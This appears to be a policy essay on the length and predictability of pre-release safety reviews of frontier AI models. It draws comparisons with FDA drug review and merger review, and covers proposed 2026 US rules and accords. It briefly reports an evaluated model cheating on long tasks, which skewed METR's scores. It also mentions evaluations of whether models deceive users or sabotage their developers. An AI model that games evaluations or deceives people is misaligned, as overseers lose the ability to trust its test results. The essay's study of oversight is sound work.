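A slower review can harm people by making them wait for something useful. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the 1992 law and its renewal were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together. They estimated that getting drugs sooner saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while faster reviews lost at most about 56,000. The loss estimate rests on the extreme assumptions that the faster reviews caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. In a related summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

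The upper limit on the harm may be too low, because it is based on reported side effects, and many side effects are never reported. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, shows how large the undercount could be. The reports suggest that Vioxx killed about 1,300 people. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used patient records to estimate that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total loss would be more than 600,000 years, about twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster reviews. Graham's figures were controversial within the FDA, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

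Fees under the law also paid for extra reviewers, and by 2005 the FDA's drug centre had more than twice as many employees as in 1981. Some of the gain in speed probably came from the extra staff. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Faster review can help most patients while a rush before the deadline lets through a few dangerous drugs.

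The balance could be quite different for AI. Delaying a model that finds security flaws by a few weeks might leave some software unprotected for longer, but it is unlikely to do nearly as much harm as a year's wait for a cancer drug. The possible harm from a mistaken release is also harder to estimate, because AI has no decades-long record of withdrawals. As with Vioxx, the harm from one bad decision about a widely used product could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

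### How long AI evaluators have had

Outside evaluators of AI models work much faster than the FDA. The durations in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles public statements up to April 2026. An AI model did the research for it, and a person spot-checked the results.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time before release |
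|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
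| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |

Companies and evaluators often don't disclose how long testing took, so these cases may not be typical. The cases also don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, before any of the models in the table, and its longest testing period was with GPT-5 a year later. The British institute's time fell from 8 days with Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

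Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. No evaluator in the table reported working for that long. METR came closest with GPT-5. It first received the model 20 working days before the release, but did its testing in about three weeks. This doesn't mean the developers broke the code, because their own staff may have tested the models for much longer.

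In the fault-finding model, a one-week review would find 30% of serious faults and a four-week review 75%. Real testers could do better or worse. A larger team can find more in a week if its members can work separately, for instance by each trying to get past a different safeguard. Extra people help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Some tests also take too long to set up before a deadline. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people using them, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Two more days might not have helped, but with another month Apollo could have reached a verdict.

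More time doesn't solve every problem. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete still varied more than twentyfold, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Another month of the same test wouldn't have settled which figure was right, because METR needed harder tasks and a better way of dealing with cheating.

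Evaluators need independence as well as time. METR disclosed that its post about Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. An evaluator that needs such approval could have months to find a fault and still be unable to tell the public about it.

The drug studies apply only partly to AI. The FDA spends months on a review and mainly examines results from trials that the company has already finished. AI evaluators have to run many of their own experiments in a week or two, so losing a few days could harm their reviews more. They also have less control over the end date, because an outside evaluator usually has to finish in time for a launch the developer has scheduled, whereas the FDA decides when to approve a drug.

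Most of the evaluators in the table would therefore have done more testing with a guaranteed 20 working days. A timetable is likely to reduce scrutiny if it cuts a review short, but not if it replaces a launch date that left too little time.

Reviewers could estimate how much more time they need by recording the day they find each fault. Suppose a team finds 10 faults in its first 10 days and six in the next 10. If each 10-day period continues to produce 60% as many as the one before, the team will eventually find 25, so nine remain after day 20. At this rate, a fault takes about 20 days to find on average, as in the model. The true number left is probably higher than nine, because testers tend to find the easy faults first. The method also doesn't measure how serious the remaining faults are, and one serious fault could matter more than all the others together.

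## Guarantees that make review times predictable

A predictability guarantee is a reviewer's promise that narrows the range of possible review times. A deadline is the obvious example, but a developer that doesn't know whether the rules cover its model, or what to submit, first needs a promise that the reviewer will answer those questions.

| Guarantee | What the reviewer promises | Uncertainty it reduces | Response it discourages | Possible cost in scrutiny |
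|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ruling on coverage | To say within days whether the rules apply | Coverage | Putting off a submission | A hasty ruling may exempt a dangerous model |
| Published criteria | To state what evidence it wants and what counts as a serious fault | Length and verdict | Waiting for a rival to go first | Developers may train models to pass known tests |
| Pre-submission meeting | To discuss a submission before it arrives | Start of the clock | Submitting an unfinished model | Meetings take testers' time |
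| Dated milestones | To report findings on set days | Length and verdict | Holding improvements back for one big launch | Developers may repair only what testers have mentioned |
| Deadline with deemed clearance | To let silence on the last day count as permission | Length | Keeping a model inside the company | Unfinished reviews let faulty models through |
| Deadline for a reasoned answer | To say yes or no by the last day, and why | Length | Keeping a model inside the company | Testers may rush |
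| Clock stops | To pause the count only for listed causes | Length | Answering slowly to use up the reviewer's time | Little, if the list includes late replies |
| Extensions on stated grounds | To take extra time only for reasons it gives in writing | Length | Withdrawing and resubmitting | Testers may avoid asking for time they need |
| Reserved review slots | To begin testing on a booked date | Start of the clock | Racing to join a queue | Testers may drop one model to start the next |
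| Published duration statistics | To report how long past reviews took | Length | Bundling out of exaggerated fear | Reviewers may hurry to look fast |
| Changes agreed in advance | To let a developer make listed changes without a new review | Coverage of updates | Bundling, or disguising a large change | Small changes may add up |

### When testers haven't finished by the deadline

The two kinds of deadline differ in who bears the loss when testers run out of time. Suppose they finish 90 of 100 reviews by day 30, and three of the other ten models have a serious fault. Under deemed clearance, all ten go on sale. If the reviewer only has to give a reasoned answer by the deadline, it can refuse all ten and finish testing them 20 days later. If each model earns $10 million a day, the developers of the seven sound models lose $1.4 billion in sales. Refusing is the better default if a faulty release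 does more than about $470 million of harm on average. A model that helped criminals carry out a major cyberattack could easily do more harm than that. The true threshold is probably lower, because customers who can't buy one model often buy another.

Deemed clearance protects developers from a reviewer that never answers. A duty to give reasons protects them much less if the reviewer can write "more testing needed" every month, so the duty has to come with a limit on extensions.

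Treating a reviewer's silence as agreement is safer for smaller questions. For instance, the rules could treat a submission as complete unless the reviewer objects within five days. If the submission turned out to be incomplete, testers might lose some time, but no model would be released as a result.

### The FDA's 2012 reform

The FDA can meet its deadlines for new drugs by refusing approval, because they only require it to act on an application. In October 2012 it started a new review program under PDUFA V, the fifth version of the 1992 law on drug companies' fees. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2013 Through 2017* describes each step of the program.

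A company should meet the FDA at least two months before applying, so that they can agree on what a complete application will contain. Once the company applies, the FDA has 60 days to check the application and can refuse to file it if parts are missing. The main review period starts only after those 60 days, and the targets are still 10 months for standard applications and six for priority ones.

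By day 74, the FDA sends the company a letter listing any serious problems that reviewers have noticed so far and the planned dates for the rest of the review. Around the middle of the review, staff call the company to report significant issues. A late-cycle meeting follows, generally two or three months before the deadline. The FDA also aims to finish its inspections two months before the deadline, which leaves time to fix any problems they find. If the company submits a major amendment, the agency can extend the deadline by three months, but normally only when the new material could lead to approval in the current round.

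*Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016), by the outside contractor Eastern Research Group, compared 171 applications under the new program with 219 from the five years before it. The FDA missed only five of the 171 deadlines. The median review took about two months longer than before, as expected from the 60-day filing period, but review times varied less. Some of the earlier reviews lasted much longer than any under the program. Most companies called the new reviews very predictable, except for inspections, which many described as a "black box".

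The share of applications approved in the first round rose from 54.8% to 79.5%. This is weaker evidence for the program than it looks, because the rate had already climbed from 40% for applications received in fiscal 2008 to 73% for those received in 2012. It was 71% in the program's first year, then 86% and 80% in the next two. Eastern Research Group pointed out that the rate depends on the quality of the applications, which the FDA doesn't control.

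The evaluation found that the share of standard drugs approved in the first round rose from 45.4% to 70%. If the program caused that rise, lengthening the first review from 10 months to 12 may have shortened the whole process. Suppose every drug that fails in the first round is approved 12 months later, after six months of further work by the company and a six-month second review. The average time to approval would then fall from 16.6 months (10 months plus 54.6% of 12) to 15.6 months (12 months plus 30% of 12).

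FDA staff said the program added to their workload, and the evaluators found that preparing for the extra meetings took effort away from reviewing. No reviewer they interviewed said this had made their own review less thorough, though a few worried that further duties might. The evaluation relied on approval rates, review times and interviews, so it can't show whether the approved drugs were safer or more dangerous. The program continues under FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

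### Why merging companies restart the clock

Most companies get a quick answer from American merger review, but a few wait a very long time. The companies usually file with both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) and then wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can complete the merger, although the government can still sue them later. An agency with doubts can demand more documents and data by issuing a second request. The companies then can't complete the merger until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed.

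The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported transactions and 41 second requests, about 2% of the transactions that could have received one. The second 30-day limit does little to help companies that receive a second request plan, because nobody knows beforehand how long complying with the request will take. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's tracker, found that the nine significant US investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.9 months on average.

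A strict deadline can also give both sides a reason to restart it. FTC staff have explained that by the end of the first 30 days they must either issue a second request or let the merger proceed, even if a little more time would settle the matter. The companies can give them that time by withdrawing the filing and submitting it again. According to the FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025), they can do this once without a new fee if the deal hasn't materially changed, they withdraw before the agency issues a second request, and they refile within two business days.

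A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*, a law firm's survey of several countries, reports that most companies that used this tactic avoided an in-depth investigation. The review of a doubtful American merger therefore often has a practical limit of about 60 days. Companies agree to the second 30 days voluntarily, but the alternative is a much longer investigation. A formal extension would give officials the same time and put their reasons on record.

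In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) published a model timing agreement for companies that receive a second request. Under it, they can first hand over the material most likely to decide the case. Dechert says the department then takes about five weeks to decide whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation. Crowell's *DOJ Revitalizes Expedited Review Process for Second Requests* adds that the companies can meet the department's antitrust leaders and get a decision within two weeks of that meeting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discusses DOJ Revival of Expedited Second Request Review* explains that in such agreements companies typically promise not to complete the merger for a certain period in return for a lighter burden.

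### The months that European deadlines leave out

Under the European Union's merger regulation (European Union, 2004), a merger is deemed cleared, and the companies can go ahead, if the Commission doesn't decide by its deadline. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and another 90 for an in-depth one. Certain events, such as an offer to change the deal, can extend these limits to 35 and 125 working days.

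The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a clearance only if a company was responsible for incorrect information, someone obtained the clearance by deceit, or the companies broke an obligation attached to it. None of the guarantees in the table protects a developer from having its model stopped after release, and a similar list of grounds would help. For AI, the list would need to include new evidence of serious danger, because people often discover a model's faults by using it.

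The European clock starts only when the Commission has complete information. It stops if the Commission has to issue a formal demand for information because of something a company did or failed to do. According to a survey by A&O Shearman, the Commission stopped the clock in every in-depth review it opened or concluded in 2025. The longest stop in the survey was in China, where the regulator paused one review for about 17 months.

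Companies also spend months discussing drafts with the Commission before they formally file, and the deadline doesn't include this time. Cook's *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (2017) measured this period from the public announcement of a merger to the formal filing. For normal-procedure cases that ended after the first review, the average rose from 53 days in 2000 to 112 in 2016. In-depth cases averaged 206 days from announcement to decision in the early 1990s and 337 days in 2011–2016. The basic legal periods covered about a quarter to a third of the total time.

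Cook is a partner at a law firm that represents merging companies. Companies caused some of the uncounted time themselves, and a few seem to have chosen a long preliminary stage to avoid an in-depth review. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, for example, was in that stage for 191 days before passing the first review. But Cook attributes much of the growth to courts, which demanded more evidence from the Commission while its deadlines hardly changed. Officials responded by collecting more information before the deadlines started to run.

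Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now has a target for this preliminary stage. Its *Mergers charter one year on* (2026) gives the target as 40 working days, with another of 25 for clearing straightforward cases. According to figures published by the Law Society, cases under the new targets averaged 39 and 24 working days respectively, down from 71 and 36 the year before. Both averages are one day below the target, so officials and companies probably use nearly all the time they have.

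Some of the old wait may have moved to before the 40 days begin. The law firm Ashurst notes that the count starts only once the CMA is satisfied that it has everything it asked for. Another firm, Davis Polk, points out that the targets aren't binding and that companies now have to supply more at the outset. The FDA handles this better, because its filing period has a fixed length and ends with a decision to accept or refuse the application.

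### Booked slots and published figures

Reserved slots help when models would otherwise arrive at random. In the earlier example of a single review team, on average a model arrived every 40 days and waited 45 days for its 30-day review to begin. If developers booked starting dates 40 days apart, no model would wait. The FDA does something similar for meetings with drug companies, aiming to hold 90% of them within 30, 60 or 75 days of the request, depending on the type of meeting. Developers might book slots for models they weren't sure of finishing, so the reviewer could charge a deposit or give unused slots to the next developer.

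Publishing statistics on review times takes little effort, but the choice of figure matters. The FDA reported that it met all 10 of its review goals in fiscal 2024, and it met at least 8 of 10 in 2025. But a goal of acting on 90% of applications on time doesn't limit how long the slowest tenth can take, and those delays may be what a developer fears most. An AI reviewer could publish the median review time and the times for the slowest tenth, both counted from the day it first received a working model. It should also list unfinished reviews. If it completed only a few reviews a year, it might have to combine several years of data to avoid revealing one company's results.

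### Changes agreed in advance

A company that makes AI software for reading X-rays may want to retrain it whenever it gets more images, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA submission. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed companies to avoid a new submission by using a predetermined change control plan.

The company submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes it, the company can make those changes without another submission. Suppose the X-ray program finds 92% of fractures. The plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of fractures in a test set that the company never uses for training. Extending the program to detect tumors would need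 its own review.

For a frontier model, a similar plan could cover stricter safeguards, cheaper versions of the same model or limited further training. In the batch-size model, a developer could release every 10 days by keeping each change too small to need a review. A plan could encourage equally small releases, but with tests approved by the reviewer and a limit on the total change since the last full review.

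The comparison with medical devices has limits. An X-ray program has one stated purpose, so the company and the FDA can agree on what would count as getting worse. But further training may give a general-purpose model abilities that nobody thought to list. A plan for such a model would therefore have to include broad tests for dangerous abilities and end automatically if any test gave a surprising result.

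Reviewers can also agree on tests before a developer runs them. Under PDUFA V, a drug company could send the FDA the design of certain major trials and get a written answer within 45 days. If the agency accepted the design, it promised not to change its mind unless a previously unrecognized public health concern emerged. An AI developer could similarly ask reviewers whether a planned test of a model's hacking ability would be good enough. The developer would then know what evidence to collect, though not whether the model would pass.

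### A timetable for one frontier model

Suppose a government reviewer combines several of these guarantees. The review period starts when the reviewer receives a working copy of the version that the developer intends to release. Within 5 days, the reviewer says whether the rules cover the model and whether anything is missing. By day 10, it finishes a quick screen and tells the developer what it found. By day 30, it gives an answer with reasons. It can extend the review once, by up to 20 days, if it writes down what it found and which tests remain. The count of days pauses only while a reply from the developer is overdue, and the reviewer's silence never counts as clearance.

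| | Sound model | Faulty model | Slow applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Covered, nothing missing | Covered, nothing missing | Covered, nothing missing |
| Day 10 | Screen finds nothing | Screen finds a serious fault | Screen finds nothing |
| Later events | None | Repaired version arrives on day 24; reviewer extends the review | Reply due on day 15 arrives on day 27; clock stops for 12 days |
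| Answer due | Day 30 | Day 50 | Day 42 |

The report on day 10 is valuable to the developer of a sound model even though it doesn't shorten the review. Suppose the screen flags one model in three, and the review takes 50 days for flagged models and 30 for the rest. Unused computers cost $4 million a day, as before. A developer that has to book them before submitting does best to book from day 30, and loses about $27 million on average because the review may be extended. If it can wait to book until the screen reports on day 10, it loses nothing.

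However, a screen can flag sound models by mistake. In the earlier example of 300 models, it flagged 76 of the 270 sound ones, so more than a quarter of developers with sound models would face an extension unless testers cleared up the doubt by day 30.

The early report gives the developer time to repair the faulty model during the review. If the repair takes 14 days, testers get the new version on day 24 and have 26 days to examine it. If the developer had first heard of the fault on day 30, it would have resubmitted on day 44, and a new 30-day review would have ended on day 74. The developer might fix only the trick that was reported, so testers should also try attacks they haven't told the developer about. If the repair fails, the reviewer refuses clearance on day 50 and explains why. A fault that first appears on day 29 can also justify an extension.

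The slow applicant shows why the rule for clock stops needs care. On day 12 the reviewer asks for test records and allows three days for a reply, but the developer takes 15. Without a clock stop, testers would have only three days left to use the records. If the clock stopped as soon as the reviewer asked a question, the deadline would move to day 45, and a reviewer short of time could get more by asking needless questions. Stopping the clock only when a reply is late holds each side responsible for its own delay.

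Under a timetable of 50 days for flagged models and 30 for all others, the average review lasts about 37 days, with a standard deviation of about 9. A review with an even chance of lasting 10 or 50 days averages 30 days, with a standard deviation of 20. Developers would therefore wait a week longer on average under the timetable, but the range of review times would be narrower. If testing begins on day 0, the fault-finding model gives a detection rate of 89% for the timetable and 66% for the unpredictable review. Stopping every review at day 30 would give a rate of 78%, so about half of the gain comes from the extension to 50 days.

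### Starting the clock at internal use

By the time a developer submits the version it plans to release, its staff may have used the model for months. The review period could instead start when a model goes into broad internal use, for example when most employees can use it or when the developer begins using it to help build its successor.

Suppose a developer's staff start using a model widely on day 0 and the release version is ready on day 60. If a 30-day review starts on day 60, the model launches on day 90. If the review starts on day 0, it ends on day 30, and the reviewer later has to check only what has changed. If that check takes 10 days, the model launches on day 70, and the developer gains $200 million in sales. Testers might also find a serious fault two months earlier, when retraining the model would disrupt fewer plans. Starting review at broad internal use would prevent a company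 from avoiding it by never releasing its best model.

If staff can keep using the model during the review, the developer loses little, but the model may do harm before testers find the fault. If they have to stop, the developer loses 30 days of internal work, worth $120 million at $4 million a day. It may also finish the release version later, and a delay of more than eight days would wipe out the remaining $80 million of its gain.

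"Broad" is hard to define. One employee can run thousands of copies of a model, so a limit on the number of users would miss some of the most intensive use. A limit on computing would be better, but a developer could stay just below it. Such a limit might also keep a new model within a small team for longer, so that the developer loses the evidence about faults that wider pilot use provides.

Early review would also bring in experimental models that developers never intend to release. If the single review team received one extra model for every four it now reviews, and each review took 30 days, the average wait for a review to begin would rise from 45 days to 225. The team would be busy 94% of the time, leaving almost no time to clear a backlog.

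An early review can't fully replace a later one, since the safeguards for public use may not exist yet. Testers could check whether the model deceives its users or can break into computer systems, but they couldn't test a filter that the developer hadn't built. Early review would also be harder to enforce, because anyone can see a public launch, while a reviewer would need company records, inspections or whistleblowers to learn that internal use had begun. Developers may also object to handing over their most secret models, particularly to a government they are in dispute with, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

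A shorter review at the start of internal use would address some of these objections. It could concentrate on dangers inside the company, such as theft, sabotage and unauthorized actions, and leave public safeguards for a full review before release. If the team spent 10 days instead of 30 on each extra model, the average wait would be about 62 days.

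## Whether a promised timetable can be believed

A deadline helps a developer plan only as far as the developer expects the reviewer to keep it, but even a partly trusted deadline has some value. Suppose a reviewer promises an answer by day 30 but sometimes takes until day 50, and the developer has booked computers from day 30 at $4 million a day. Each late answer then costs the developer $80 million in unused capacity, plus lost sales. If the reviewer is late one time in ten, the average waste is $8 million per review. If it is late half the time, the average is $40 million.

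Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may break a promise it made sincerely. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to live. It could announce that it will never build dams there, and people who believed this would build their houses elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build there anyway, and the government builds the dams.

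A review deadline can fail in the same way. Officials might promise an answer by day 30 so that developers submit early and share their evidence. But if on day 30 the testers have a result they can't explain, officials have a reason to break the promise. Two more weeks of testing might find a fault, and a delay can't discourage a submission the developer has already made. Developers who expect officials to reason this way won't count on an answer by day 30.

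In the flood plain example, everyone would be better off if the government couldn't build dams. It isn't obvious that preventing reviewers from extending deadlines would also be better. It would help only if developers' responses to broken promises caused more harm than the faults that extensions would catch.

### What the US government has promised

Developers can't sue to enforce the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. By the order's terms, agencies can carry it out only with money that Congress provides. A president can also replace the order at any time.

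Officials have even denied that there was a hold to put a date on. In July, one told Axios that OpenAI hadn't needed permission to release GPT-5.6, even though the company had held it back at the administration's request. If the government isn't holding a model back, it can't promise when the hold will end, and the company is responsible if it waits too long.

On 4 August, five Democratic senators argued in a letter to the administration that a rigorous and predictable review needs a law (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked the administration to explain its timelines for decisions, its standards for emergency action and how a company could appeal. They also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if access to American ones seemed unreliable, and noted that a Chinese lab's share price had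 roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since many other things could have moved the price.

### The accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

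- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The four layers are promises by the companies, and none commits the government to answer a developer by a set date. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished. Companies therefore can't tell from the accord how long the voluntary system will last.

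The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for being late. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that a roadmap for technical controls is due by the same date and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

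These dates don't set how long a review will take. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December without either of them knowing how long the auditor will need for the next model. An auditor who checks the company's controls once a year needn't delay any release. But if companies start waiting for the auditor's approval before each launch, they will also have to predict how long that approval takes. They could prevent this by including time limits in the January standards.

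### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

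The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) lists three time limits, all of which bind developers. They would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to national security. A developer could use the 45-day minimum to work out its earliest possible launch date, but not when the board will have finished.

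An earlier Warner bill, introduced in July, would have made the wait more predictable. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that developers would give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. They wouldn't need approval or have to make changes the agency suggested, and the bill doesn't provide for tests that are unfinished after 21 days. A developer could therefore launch its model 21 days after handing it over, whatever the testers had found.

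In the fault-finding model, testers find 65% of serious faults in 21 days and 89% in 45 days. But under the July bill, finding faults would make the public safer only if developers chose to fix them. The penalty for refusing access starts at $100,000 a day, which is 1% of the revenue of an AI model that earns $10 million a day. A company might pay that to avoid a review it feared, although it would also risk its relations with the government.

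Cruz said the September bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Judges could make a timetable more believable, because an agency would have to persuade them that it needed more time. They would have to rule within days, or the appeal would add to the delay.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that other senators were considering a stronger power, which would let the government stop unsafe releases. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the parties had stalled. A law that let reviewers block releases but set no deadline would give them more control without giving developers more certainty about dates.

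### Whether reputation is enough

Critics of voluntary review argue that it can't offer a firm promise, because nobody can enforce one and because other parts of the government remain free to act. A testing centre can promise when its own tests will end, but it can't control what other offices do afterwards. The export-control order against Fable 5, for example, came after government testers had examined the model's safeguards.

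A review can be voluntary for developers and still have deadlines that the reviewer takes seriously. The FDA met almost all its deadlines under the 2012 program, and Britain's merger authority has met its non-binding targets on average. Both agencies deal with the same companies and law firms repeatedly and publish their results, so a broken promise would damage their reputations.

Suppose breaking a promise once is worth four points to officials, perhaps because it gives them time to settle a doubt. Developers then trust them less and share less evidence, which makes each later review worth one point less. If there is always a chance p that the same officials will handle another review, they can expect to handle p/(1 − p) more. When p is 90%, they can expect nine more reviews, so they would lose nine points to gain four and should keep the promise. When p is 50%, they can expect only one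 more, so they should break it. The two choices are equally good when p is 80%.

Frontier developers release models often, which should make officials care about their own reputation for keeping promises. Instability like CAISI's in the autumn of 2026 has the opposite effect, because officials who expect to leave soon have less to lose from breaking a promise. Their successors may also not feel bound by it.

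Secrecy also weakens the reputational penalty for breaking a promise. If only a quarter of developers learn about a broken promise and the rest go on cooperating, the penalty for officials at 90% falls from nine points to 2.25, and they do better to break the promise. A public list of promised and actual dates would restore most of the penalty. The list should distinguish missed deadlines from extensions that reviewers justified in writing. Otherwise, a reviewer that took extra time over a dangerous model would look as unreliable as one that missed its deadline through poor administration.

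### Paying for enough reviewers

Reviewers can't keep to a promised timetable if too many models arrive at once. Suppose the accord's six signatories each submit a model every two months, or 36 a year, and a team needs 30 days for each. Three teams could just keep up if the models arrived evenly. But if all six companies submitted in the same week, three models would wait for a free team, and their answers would come on day 60. Six teams could start on all the models immediately, but they would be reviewing only about half the time.

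A believable 30-day promise therefore requires about twice the review capacity that the average caseload suggests. Teams could use their spare time to develop new tests, though they might have less of it than expected. Google alone would occupy about two and a half teams if it kept up its autumn pace of four models in seven weeks.

CAISI's position depends on the Commerce Department. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre in its present form and that the bill would establish it in law. A separate Senate bill would do the same and extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A later secretary would find it harder to close or reorganize a centre established in law, but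 Congress would still have to fund it.

Developers could pay for the reviewers instead, as drug companies do. At $2 million a review, 36 reviews would bring in $72 million a year. If the reviewer had to refund the fee for every late answer and a third of its answers were late, it would lose $24 million. A $2 million refund would hardly help a developer that had lost $200 million in sales over 20 days, but having to pay refunds would give the reviewer's managers a strong reason to hire enough staff.

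It would also give testers a reason to rush, as the drug studies suggest. The reviewer should therefore keep the fee if it gives either a reasoned answer or a written extension by the deadline. Because there are few developers, the reviewer might also hesitate to upset any of them. If six companies contribute equally, each provides a sixth of the budget. An annual charge that didn't depend on the verdicts or on how many models a company submitted would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

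King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could promise review times in its contracts with members and raise its fees when the caseload grew. But it would have more reason than a public agency to please the companies that paid for it, and it couldn't stop the government from withdrawing a model afterwards.

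### Stopping a model after clearance

If users discovered a serious danger in a cleared model, a government that had promised never to reopen a clearance would have to leave the model on sale or break its promise. Developers therefore have to accept some risk that the government will later stop sales, but the size of that risk depends on how the law limits the government's power to do so.

Suppose one cleared model in 50 turns out to be dangerous, and stopping it prevents $1 billion of harm. A stop lasts 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, and costs the developer $190 million in sales. If officials can act on any suspicion, they also stop four sound models for every dangerous one. If they can act only on a list of known dangers, they stop no sound models but miss half the dangerous ones. The table shows the average net benefit per release, with a second column for dangerous models that would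 do $10 billion of harm.

| Power to stop a cleared model | $1 billion danger | $10 billion danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Listed dangers only | $8.1m | $98.1m |
| Any danger, no time limit | $1.0m | $181.0m |
| Any danger, but stops of sound models end after 7 days | $10.6m | $190.6m |

The case for discretion is strongest when the possible harm is very large. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the list does better than unlimited discretion because wrongful stops are expensive. At $10 billion, discretion does better, because the list misses half of the dangers and that is far worse than stopping some sound models. A list written today would also leave out any new dangers from next year's models.

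A time limit keeps most of the benefit of discretion and costs developers less, as long as officials can tell within a week which models are dangerous. If even one dangerous model in 20 went back on sale because officials couldn't prove their case in time, the limit would no longer be an improvement in the $10 billion column. Officials should therefore be able to renew a stop, but only if they give their evidence to an independent judge and tell the developer what repair would end the stop.

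Some American proposals include an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong analysis, lists one among the main parts of the House's FRONTIER Act, along with transparency reports and independent audits. The five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Under a rule that drew this distinction, Anthropic could have argued in June that the Amazon researchers' technique called for fixing the model rather than withdrawing it, and the government would have had to explain why it disagreed.
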